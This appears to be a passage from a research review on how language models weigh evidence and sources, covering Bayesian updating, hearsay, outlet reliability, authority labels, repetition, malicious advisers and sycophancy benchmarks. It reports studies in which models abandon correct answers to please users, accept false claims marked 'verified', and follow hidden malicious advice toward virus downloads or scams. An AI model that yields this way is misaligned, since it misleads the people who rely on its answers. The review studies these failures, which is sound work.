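Most evidence comes without counts or likelihoods, but researchers can still test whether stronger evidence moves a model further. In a 2025 experiment that Jhang describes, Kim and colleagues compared models' stated confidence on science questions with and without supporting evidence. They varied the evidence's strength partly through its source, which was either a peer-reviewed paper by a university professor or an anonymous blog post. Confidence rose with true evidence, as Bayes' rule requires, but the models responded less consistently to other kinds of evidence, and high confidence didn't guarantee a correct answer. All the evidence for these comparisons favored the correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether models lower their confidence when they should.

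*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tests language models on evidence for and against a defendant. The models generally responded more to stronger evidence, but the order mattered. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply. Under Bayes' rule, if the weak evidence still pointed towards guilt, it should have raised that probability slightly. The models may have averaged the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up.

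Igoe and colleagues estimated the right size for updates without known likelihood ratios by comparing models' updates with what turned out to be true. For example, a model might give two groups of biological hypotheses the same credence, then see a new result that raises its log-odds by 10 decibans for the first group and hardly changes them for the second. If the update was the right size, the odds of being true should be ten times as high in the first group. If they are only twice as high, the result justified about 3 decibans, and the slope of outcomes against updates is 0.3.

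Every model had a slope below 1, which here means it overreacted. An open Qwen3 model answering without reasoning had the lowest slope, 0.13, and its updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better. On average, the updates went in the right direction, but the models often misjudged how relevant the evidence was. In the experiments on cancer drugs, all of them gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works in the same way.

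Imran and colleagues found that updates were too small, but this need not conflict with Igoe and colleagues' finding, because the two studies use different standards. Imran and colleagues compare the size of an update with what the model's own likelihoods imply, while Igoe and colleagues compare it with what the outcomes justify. A model could fall short of the first standard and exceed the second if it greatly overestimated how much each result revealed. The models and tasks also differed. The biochemical study of sequential decisions supports Igoe and colleagues' finding, since it rules out the explanation that models were giving too much weight to their prior information.

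Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the weight of a supporting and an opposing result together equals the sum of their separate weights, as it should. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the two differed by 7.5 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds. The model supplied all the numbers, so the discrepancy can't be a disagreement about the strength of the evidence.

### "Someone said that"

Jhang's experiment comes closest to testing the difference between a claim and a report of it. It uses short everyday scenes. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes this less likely. Jhang introduced each new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and tested 15 configurations of models and settings.

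With the first wording, the probabilities of all 15 models moved in the labeled direction, by averages of 16 to 29 percentage points. The second wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 models, with no clear reduction in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model. It is reasonable for hearsay to have a smaller effect, but nobody knows how much smaller it should have been, because the scenes have no correct probabilities. Jhang makes no claim about the right size of an update.

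GPT-6.1 Sol discounted hearsay mainly when it undermined the statement. Its average drop shrank from 24.7 to 16.5 points, while its average rise after supporting hearsay shrank only from 25.9 to 23.3. OLMo-2 discounted almost only hearsay that supported the statement.

Hearsay also raised the share of updates that went the wrong way, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. In the source model, a report from someone who may be unreliable has less effect than the fact itself, but it has the opposite effect only if the speaker is likely to mislead. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Chance could explain part of the increase, though. Answers vary from one call to the next, so when the average update is closer to zero, more individual updates will fall on the wrong side of zero.

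### How to test rigidity

Jeffrey's rule combines the law of total probability with rigidity. The law makes the credence in H a weighted average of the credences in H given C and given not-C, and rigidity keeps those two conditional credences fixed. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) notes that a new medical scan can violate rigidity by changing a patient's risk even when the diagnosis stays the same.

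Researchers have begun to test the first requirement. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether a frontier model's direct probability estimate matches the one obtained by averaging over possible explanations. But a model could pass this test before and after reading a page even if it changed its conditional credences in between for no reason.

There appears to be no direct test of rigidity in language models, but there is one in people. Zhao and Osherson, in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, asked participants for probabilities in Jeffrey's candlelight example and in two other scenarios, one where rigidity seemed justified and one where it didn't. The answers roughly agreed with Jeffrey's rule.

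A similar test for models could use the chief-executive case. The researcher asks for four credences: that Ben has the job (C), that the company will change its strategy (H), that it will do so if Ben has the job, and that it will do so if he doesn't. The researcher then adds a web page naming Ben and asks for all four again. Suppose the model starts with the figures used earlier, 5%, 12.5%, 60% and 10%. After reading the page it gives C 32%, for which Jeffrey's rule requires 26% for H, but it gives H 40%. The conditional credences show what went wrong:

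| After the page | H if Ben has the job | H if he doesn't | Average that coherence requires | Stated credence in H | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 10% | 26% | 40% | Rigid but incoherent |
| Second model | 80% | 21% | 40% | 40% | Coherent but not rigid |

Each question should have a fresh chat, because in a shared chat the model can repeat its earlier conditional credences and appear rigid. Answers will then vary between chats, and an irrelevant page would show how much they vary when there is no reason to change. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting an average shift of 5 points takes about 60 pairs of answers. The test also needs a page that should change the conditional credences, such as one adding that Ben plans to sell the factories. If the model keeps them fixed even then, it isn't following Jeffrey's rule for the right reason.

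One can measure a model's conditional credences directly or calculate them from its credences in combinations of the two statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both methods for a related purpose. The calculation is sensitive to small errors when C is improbable. If a model gives 3% to "Ben has the job and the strategy changes" and 5% to "Ben has the job", the result is 60%, but if those figures were rounded to the nearest whole percentage, the unrounded ones could give anything from 45% to 78%. Direct questions should say "if it turns out that Ben has the job", since "if Ben had the job" invites the model to imagine a different world.

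Jhang's two wordings suggest a cheaper test that needs no conditional questions. Let u be the model's credence in a sentence before anyone mentions it, and q its credence after hearing that someone said it. If rigidity holds, Jeffrey's rule implies that for any related claim H:

change in H after hearsay / change in H after learning the sentence = (q − u) / (1 − u)

The right-hand side doesn't contain H, so if hearsay about the festival moves a model's credence in rain half as far as learning of the festival does, it should also move its credence in "the streets are crowded" half as far. Jhang's data can't show whether models do this, because each new sentence comes with only one statement to judge. Including several statements for each sentence would be enough to test it, as long as someone's mentioning the festival isn't itself evidence about the crowds.

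## Do language models give sources the weight their reliability earns?

In the source model, a more reliable source justifies a larger update, so a language model should move its estimate further towards a figure from a careful newspaper than towards the same figure from a careless one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with the names of real news outlets and found that an outlet's reliability made almost no difference to how far the models updated.

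Ashkinaze and colleagues asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told it that a named outlet had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so about one in five was correct. The 132 outlets differed in popularity and reliability. The researchers took reliability from a score that combines several organisations' ratings. The benchmark had nearly 670,000 trials.

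They judged the answers by three axioms:

- Source discernment: a model should update more for a more reliable source.
- Truth discernment: a model should update more when a claim brings it closer to the truth than when it doesn't.
- Correct defence: a model whose answer is correct should keep it when a source says something different.

The scores for the first two are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They compare the size of the update with the outlet's reliability, or with how much closer the outlet's figure was to the truth than the model's first answer. The third score is the share of correct answers that survived a wrong figure. Here are five of the 13 models:

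| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. The low scores may partly reflect the measure, which pools updates in each question's own units, so differences in scale between, for example, a percentage and a population could hide the effect of the outlet. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing two outlets that gave the same figure for the same question. Counting ties as half, models moved further for the more reliable outlet only 51% to 52% of the time. Ties pull this result towards 50%, so the models may be a little more discerning than it suggests.

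An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). Newer and larger models generally did better on the other two axioms but not on this one. GPT-5 was the most recent model in the test, so systems from late 2026 may behave differently.

A model could fail in this way because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable or because it doesn't use the information it has. To find out which, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet before updating. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference scores, so the models had some information about reliability. Yet source discernment rose only to 0.09. Source discernment was 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings instead of the reference scores.

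If a model's rating depended only on the outlet, source discernment should be very roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, which is twice the observed value. The models gave their ratings after seeing the outlet's figure, so they may have marked an outlet down when its figure looked wrong. Doing so is correct under the source model, but it would mean part of the 0.46 reflects the figures rather than the outlets.

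The models may have treated "this outlet said so" as hearsay from the user. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by telling two small models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, that the models had found the outlet's statement in their own web search, but source discernment stayed near zero.

Nobody knows what the ideal score for source discernment is on these questions. It is surely above zero, but it could be well below 1, because the reliability ratings are about news, while many of the questions are about old surveys and development statistics. A partisan site that distorts politics may copy a World Bank figure as accurately as any other source.

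### Can a model follow the three axioms?

Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American chatbot users. More than 90% agreed with the first two axioms and 84% with the third. This is good evidence of what users want from a chatbot. A rule for updating also has to be one the model can follow using the information it has.

Source discernment meets this condition and follows from the reliability formula, except when two sources, such as Ann's press office and a group that wants Ben to have the job, would make different mistakes.

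Correct defence is a reasonable hope for final answers, but it can't serve as a rule for updating, because applying it requires knowing which answers are correct. In one of the survey's examples, a chatbot correctly says that New York has 62 counties and a source says 72. Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to 62 and 2% to 72, the source has an 80% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source would say 72 only 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 201, the probability of 72 rises to 80%, and the model should abandon its correct answer. If it had instead assigned 99% to 62 and 0.2% to 72, it should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 71%, since staying at 99% would satisfy the correct defence axiom but violate Bayes' rule.

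Truth discernment compares a model's updates with the correct answer, which the model may have no way to determine. A model that could produce the right figure would usually have given it the first time. One that couldn't may still identify a figure as right or absurd when shown it, but that depends more on knowledge of the subject than on skill in weighing sources. Consistent with this, models updated best on the question sets where their first answers were most accurate.

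A model can also score badly because of a fairly harmless habit. Suppose it correctly answers 60, then moves a tenth of the way towards any figure it is given. The figures 20, 30, 120 and 180 move it by 4, 3, 6 and 12. Its truth discernment on this question is −1, the lowest possible score, because worse figures move it further, even though it gives every figure the same small weight. A negative score like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's therefore doesn't show that a model prefers falsehoods.

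The raw outcomes are easier to interpret. In 22.1% of trials, a model with a wrong answer moved further from the truth, and in 21.3% it moved closer. In another 8.2%, a model gave up a correct answer. The outlets' figures made answers worse more often than they made them better, but only one figure in five was correct, and a real search would return a much higher share.

### Experts, friends and students

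Models that hardly distinguish between real newspapers still respond strongly to a source's stated rank. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to exam questions to tell the model which option a certain person thought was right. On medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without the line. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong option and by 36 when a board-certified physician did. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident.

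Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but under the source model, sources with more expertise should get more weight. When the physician endorsed the right option, accuracy rose by 38 points. On these figures, listening to physicians improves accuracy as long as they are right more than about 48% of the time. The student's effect is harder to defend, because a student's endorsement of the right option lowered accuracy by 13 points, as if a first-year student's opinion were evidence against an answer. The experiment took answers directly from the probabilities of the options, without letting the language models write anything first, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

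*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models with prompts saying that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Bajaj and Tiganj chose the group's answer at random. When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed it 37% of the time on average, compared with 16% when nine other language models gave it. Friends had about as little influence as the other language models.

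The expert label didn't indicate reliability in this design, but nothing in the models' input showed that. When nine experts gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.3 70B's odds for that answer typically rose by a factor of about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. If all nine answers were independent, these updates would be correct for experts who are right 71% of the time, language models that are right 60% of the time and friends who are right 56% of the time. None of these accuracy estimates is unreasonably high. The update on the experts' answers would be too large mainly if the experts had consulted each other.

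### What is the word "verified" worth?

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that claims about a source, such as "this quote is from an expert", take no effort to make, so they tell listeners little when the speaker's interests may differ from their own.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, told models that a "verified source" had given a particular wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, this note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion reversed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording the most. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it, but it often accepted Zhou and colleagues' medical falsehoods, so a model that resists one kind of false note may accept another.

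A verified source would justify a large update, but the model has only a note calling the source verified, and that note is itself a report. Suppose one such note in ten comes from someone who would push this answer whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 10, and a model that gave the answer a 1% chance should raise it to no more than about 9%. The right update depends on who can write the word "verified". A developer's search tool may attach it only after a genuine check, whereas anyone can put it on a web page.

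In most of the models, a user who claimed to be an expert on the subject had less influence than the verified source. To investigate this difference, Kumar and Chopra compared the open models' internal activations with and without a source's endorsement, and took the average difference as a "source direction". They built a "user direction" in the same way, then removed each from the activations and measured how often the model still agreed with a wrong answer. The table gives the change in that rate in percentage points.

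| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction or the source direction mainly affected the model's agreement with that party. In OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The two routes to agreement are therefore only partly separate, but separate enough that training a model not to give in to users may leave it just as willing to give in to sources. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether models could still learn from a correct source after the removal.

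### When one account says it twice

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on invented people, places and products, so that the models could not rely on memorized facts. They showed each model two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Like the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested, they also favored popular sources, in this case newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

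Repetition reversed the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against tables from social media, and measured how far the extra support moved the models' preference:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift | Which side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One account, table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two accounts, one table each | 34 points | Social media |
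| Two accounts named above one table | 6 points | Government |

A source model would give some weight to a second account that might be independent, but none to a second copy from the same account. The language models did nearly the opposite, responding strongly to seeing the same text twice and only weakly to the number of sources behind it. Unlike in Sun and colleagues' test of repetition, the prompts didn't tell the models to follow either side, so repetition can't have worked by reinforcing an instruction.

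Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced its effect but did not remove it. Training worked better when Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by 78%, even though it used only newspapers and individuals as sources and the test used governments and social media.

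Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for these tests. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model called one source more credible but had given it less weight when the tables disagreed.

### Statistics that can't be right

A source can also look expert by using technical language. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, and then each model gave its own estimate. One source described a sound method and added statistics that were either plausible or impossible. In one impossible case, it claimed a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when an interval that narrow would require a sample of millions.

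When the models reviewed a claim containing an impossible statistic by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In a chat, they often gave its source more weight because of the claim. Averaged over three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

The results behind the average differ widely between subjects. In the customer retention chat, which contained the narrow interval, valid statistics raised the source's share of the total influence on Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 72%, but impossible ones left it at 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also gave the impossible interval almost no credit. In marketing, the models seldom recognised the flaw even in isolation, so they could hardly have discounted it. The best evidence of a real failure comes from public health. Opus identified the flaw there in 96% of its reviews, but in the chat the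 impossible statistic gave the source a larger share of influence (84%) than the valid one did (75%).

A model that only ignores the impossible interval still gives its source too much weight. Someone who reports a result that can't occur has made a serious mistake or invented it, so the model should give that source less weight than if it had reported no statistics.

Some models in Pradhan and Goley's study responded selectively to instructions to check the numbers, although they conclude that such instructions produce blanket scepticism. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source in question). When they told Opus to verify that the statistics were consistent, its reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones.

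### Does a model consider what the source wants?

A well-informed source may still want to mislead. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wu and colleagues that models can account for a source's incentives almost perfectly in simple experiments, but do worse with realistic material such as online advertising.

Robinson and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, in riskier settings. The models had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, choose the best deal from listings that included a scam, or pick the code that fixed a security flaw. An adviser, played by GPT-5, had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. The models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, 91% with helpful advice, and about 31% with malicious advice. At these rates, advice improves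 a model's success on average only if more than two thirds of its advisers are honest.

The models could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1 before acting, every model's average rating was positive for helpful advice and negative for malicious advice. As with the ratings of news outlets, these ratings had too little effect on the models' decisions.

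They then wrote a program that uses those ratings to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness by Bayes' rule, compares this with the model's own ability at the task, and decides whether to follow the advice. With the program, models did about as well with malicious advice as with none, and they kept most of the benefit of helpful advice. There were only 24 tasks, though, and each adviser was either wholly helpful or wholly malicious. The program also judges the adviser by the model's own opinions, which can entrench a mistake.

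### Why do labels count for more than track records?

GPT-5 had a source discernment of only 0.03 with real news outlets, but it does use a track record when the prompt contains one. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave it and five other models a log of two villagers' forecasts of a river's level. One villager had been right 18 times out of 20, and the other 10 times out of 20. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the more accurate villager, with differences ranging from 15.5 to 41 percentage points. A Bayesian with no initial opinion about the river or the villagers would give the two forecasts 86% and 50% credence, a difference of 36 points. The difference was 38 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 for GPT-5.

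Five of the models also trusted the better forecaster more on other subjects, such as whether conditions in the goat pens were causing a fever. The differences there were 18 to 30 points, which seems too large, since skill at predicting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes illness. Ratings of news outlets have the same problem when the question isn't about news.

Stating a source's accuracy as a percentage in the prompt has a less consistent effect than giving a log. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) used prompts that attributed a wrong option either to "a subject expert" or to a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how many initially correct answers changed to the wrong option.

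| Model | Subject expert | Correct 90% of the time | Correct 50% | Correct 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66% | 59% | 9% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 26% | 28% | 27% |

If a question has ten options and a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the three percentages imply likelihood ratios of 81, 9 and 2.25. Gemma and Claude responded to the difference, but GPT-5.4 barely did and Qwen didn't at all. Every model followed the expert more often than the source that was right nine times out of ten. This is more likely an effect of the word "expert" itself than of an assumption that experts are right even more often, which is doubtful on hard exam questions. Ravikiran and Vohra turned extended reasoning off where they could, so a model that reasoned about the percentages might use them better.

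On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, and one that is never right rules out whatever it suggests. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* reports that two small open models became more likely to choose the suggested answer in both cases. They became less likely to choose an answer when the prompt said outright that it was wrong, so they could respond to a denial but didn't infer one from a source's 0% accuracy.

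These results suggest why models can defer to experts and still ignore real outlets' records of accuracy. A word like "expert" or "verified" puts the source's supposed reliability in the prompt, in a form common in the models' training text. When the prompt gives only an outlet's name, the model has to recall how accurate the outlet has been, which few texts state directly, and then apply that information. Popularity may be easier to learn because popular outlets appear more often in the training text. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn it as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

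The experiments also differ in ways that make labels seem to have a stronger effect. A physician and a first-year student differ in reliability much more than two news sites do, at least on questions that have little to do with news. The label studies count switches to a single wrong option, while the news benchmark measures a correlation among numerical estimates that vary for many other reasons.

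A single experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking a model the same questions with the source described in four ways: an outlet's name alone, the name with a record such as "right in 18 of 20 checks", the record alone, and a label such as "a reliable newspaper". If the record changed the model's answers but the name didn't, the main problem would be recall, and a search tool could solve much of it by showing each outlet's record beside its results. If a famous name outweighed a poor record, supplying the record wouldn't be enough.

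## When is moving toward the user's opinion a rational update, and when is it sycophancy?

When a user tells a language model "I think it's shingles", that statement is a report from a source, and the reliability formula applies to it as it does to a web page.

Suppose a user describes a patient's rash, and the model gives shingles a probability of 30%. The user then says they are a doctor, have examined the patient and think it is shingles. If doctors in that position say this 80% of the time when the patient has shingles and 10% of the time when the patient doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability should rise to 77%. A model that stayed at 30% would be stubborn. If the user is instead a layperson who knows only the description that the model has already read, their guess adds almost no evidence. The probability should then stay close to 30%, and a model that raised it to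 77% would be sycophantic.

A model should give weight to information it lacks and the user has, whatever the user's rank. A patient with no medical training can report that the skin hurt for two days before the rash appeared, while a doctor's bare opinion on a textbook fact may add very little to what a model learned in training. A user with no new information can still be worth listening to if the model may have reasoned badly, just as two people who get different totals from the same column of figures both have a reason to check.

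Sycophancy is the part of a shift toward the user's opinion that the user's evidence doesn't justify. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that we should judge an update by the evidence available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right.

### Do models agree in order to please?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people rate agreeable answers more highly, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the prospect of approval still matters when a model answers. They gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, exam questions with a user's wrong opinion. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The wrong opinion had about the same effect either way. Models also followed the same wrong claim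 far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user.

Deference to users therefore looks like part of a general tendency to use whatever the prompt contains. Training could still be the cause, because it could have produced a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did.

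Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is hard to defend as rational. Under Bayes' rule, an objection with a likelihood ratio of 9 should reduce confidence in an answer from 80% to 31%, but from 99% only to 92%, so it should overturn only the less firmly held answer.

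### BASIL: comparing the shift with the model's own numbers

*BASIL* tries to distinguish sycophancy from rational updating without relying on a known right answer. It uses three kinds of uncertain question: how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would find some behavior acceptable. For each outcome X and piece of evidence E, the researchers ask the model for four probabilities: X, E if X is true, E if X is false, and X given E. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate from the first three what the fourth should have been.

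For example, a model might give a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal. It then considers a new fact, which it thinks is 60% likely if the negotiation will end in a deal and 30% likely if it won't. These estimates imply a 57% posterior probability of a deal.

*BASIL* measures the model's posterior with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger's opinion ("Maria believes there will be a deal"), and with the user's ("I believe there will be a deal"). Suppose the model answers 60%, 63% and 75%. The user's opinion doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, while Maria's raises them only to about 1.7. *BASIL* attributes the difference to the opinion being the user's.

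The table gives the average shifts in natural log-odds, where a shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The two parts don't add exactly to the total.

| Model | Total shift toward the user | Shift toward a third party | Extra shift for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
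| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's movement toward the user's opinion would have happened whoever held that opinion, and its extra shift for the user was less than half of Phi-4's. Without the third-party condition, GPT-4o mini would have seemed more sycophantic than Phi-4, because it moved further in total. The models are mostly small or old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

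*BASIL* also measures whether the user's opinion moves the model further from its Bayesian posterior. The opinion moved the model further away when it had already updated too much, and usually moved it closer when it had updated too little. The first result is true by construction, because raising an estimate that is already too high must increase the error.

A more serious problem is that the Bayesian posterior accounts for E but not for the user's opinion. By this measure, a model that moves from 57% to 60% when the user predicts a deal has made an error, even if the user is one of the negotiators. The third-party comparison doesn't fully fix this, because it assumes the user knows exactly as much as Maria, and a user asking about their own negotiation probably knows more. A model may also overreact to Maria, in which case GPT-4o mini's small extra shift isn't evidence of good judgement.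 Finding the justified shift would also require estimating how likely this user would be to predict a deal if one was coming and if one wasn't.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent posteriors. The training target was the same whether the prompt contained the user's opinion, a third party's or none. The extra shift toward the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift toward a third party's rose from about zero to 0.66. When they asked each question five times, the total shift toward the user's opinion increased from 0.51 to 0.77. A second training method, which rewarded the more consistent of two answers, reduced the total shift under both ways of asking.

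### The Pander Score: how far answers follow the user

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures sycophancy in ordinary prose, since people seldom ask a chatbot for a percentage. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, wrote about 32 realistic messages on each of 349 claims about subjects such as nutrition, history and politics. The messages ranged from sceptical to convinced. The same models then judged how much credence each message and each reply expressed in the claim, by estimating what someone who sincerely wrote the text would pay for a bet returning $1 if the claim was true.

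For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

log-odds of the reply = α + β × log-odds of the user's message

Here α accounts for how plausible the model finds the claim, and β is how far the model's reply moves when the user's attitude moves. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. If a user goes from 50% to 90%, a model that starts at 50% goes to 61% if its score is 20 and to 82% if its score is 70.

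The score has a conversational version and an instructional version. In conversational messages the user wants an answer, while in instructional ones the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted, such as drafting a notice that repeats a doubtful health statistic. Botas and colleagues kept only messages where a good reply should depend on whether the claim is true, which excluded debate practice. They tested 18 models, and the table shows the flagship models of August 2026.

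| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Inkling | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Every model deferred more when given instructions. This is worrying because the damage is easy to miss. If a doctor writes "The patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk. Write a report motivating discharge", a model that doubts the premise should say so, and it can still write the report.

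The ranking of the models is more reliable than their exact scores. Every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher in conversation on messages written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, so Claude Fable 5's average score of 1 doesn't establish that it ignores users' opinions. Its score also varied by subject. It scored 17 on moral claims and 11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science, where its replies moved slightly away from the user's view.

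### Is zero the right target?

On these claims, the right amount of movement toward the user's opinion is close to zero. Botas and colleagues chose claims on which a user was unlikely to have information the model lacked, told the models writing the messages to leave out new evidence, and discarded any message that either of two judges flagged as containing some. A model's prior already accounts for the fact that many people think social media harms teenagers, so this user's agreement should hardly change it.

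The screening for evidence is hard to check because the judges flagged only 1.6% of messages. On 77 messages that people also rated, the judges flagged one and the people flagged five, with none in common. If the judges missed some evidence, part of a model's slope was justified.

Users know more than a model about their own symptoms, their colleagues and what is on their screen, so zero movement toward the user's opinion would be the wrong target for many of the questions people ask. A model that never moved would get a perfect score on the test but be useless to a doctor who has examined a patient's rash. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well, and they don't intend the score as a training target.

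### Telling good corrections from bad ones

A fairer test includes users who are right. *Correction or Manipulation?* sorted questions into those a model consistently answered correctly and those to which it consistently gave the same wrong answer. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second, with the same wording and no argument. The hit rate H is how often the model gave way when the user was right, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it gave way when the user was wrong.

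Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, turns these rates into two separate measures. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The first measure, d′, is how well the model distinguishes good corrections from bad ones, and a score of 0 means it can't distinguish them at all. The second, c, is its general tendency to resist correction. A negative c means the model readily accepts corrections, whether or not the user is right. The table shows the results when the user simply disagreed.

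| Model | Gave way to a wrong user | Gave way to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | too close to 100% to estimate | too close to 100% to estimate |

Llama would rank first on a test that counted only accepted corrections. A test that counted only abandoned answers would not show that GPT-6 Luna rejected more than half of the valid corrections. Citing a textbook made DeepSeek perform worse. It gave way to 97% of users who were wrong and cited invented textbooks, and to 93% of users who were right and cited real ones.

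Refusing to yield is no solution, as a hypothetical set of 100 disputes shows. The user is right in half of them, and the models below either keep their answer or adopt the user's.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Valid corrections accepted | Final answers right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Distinguishes between users | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

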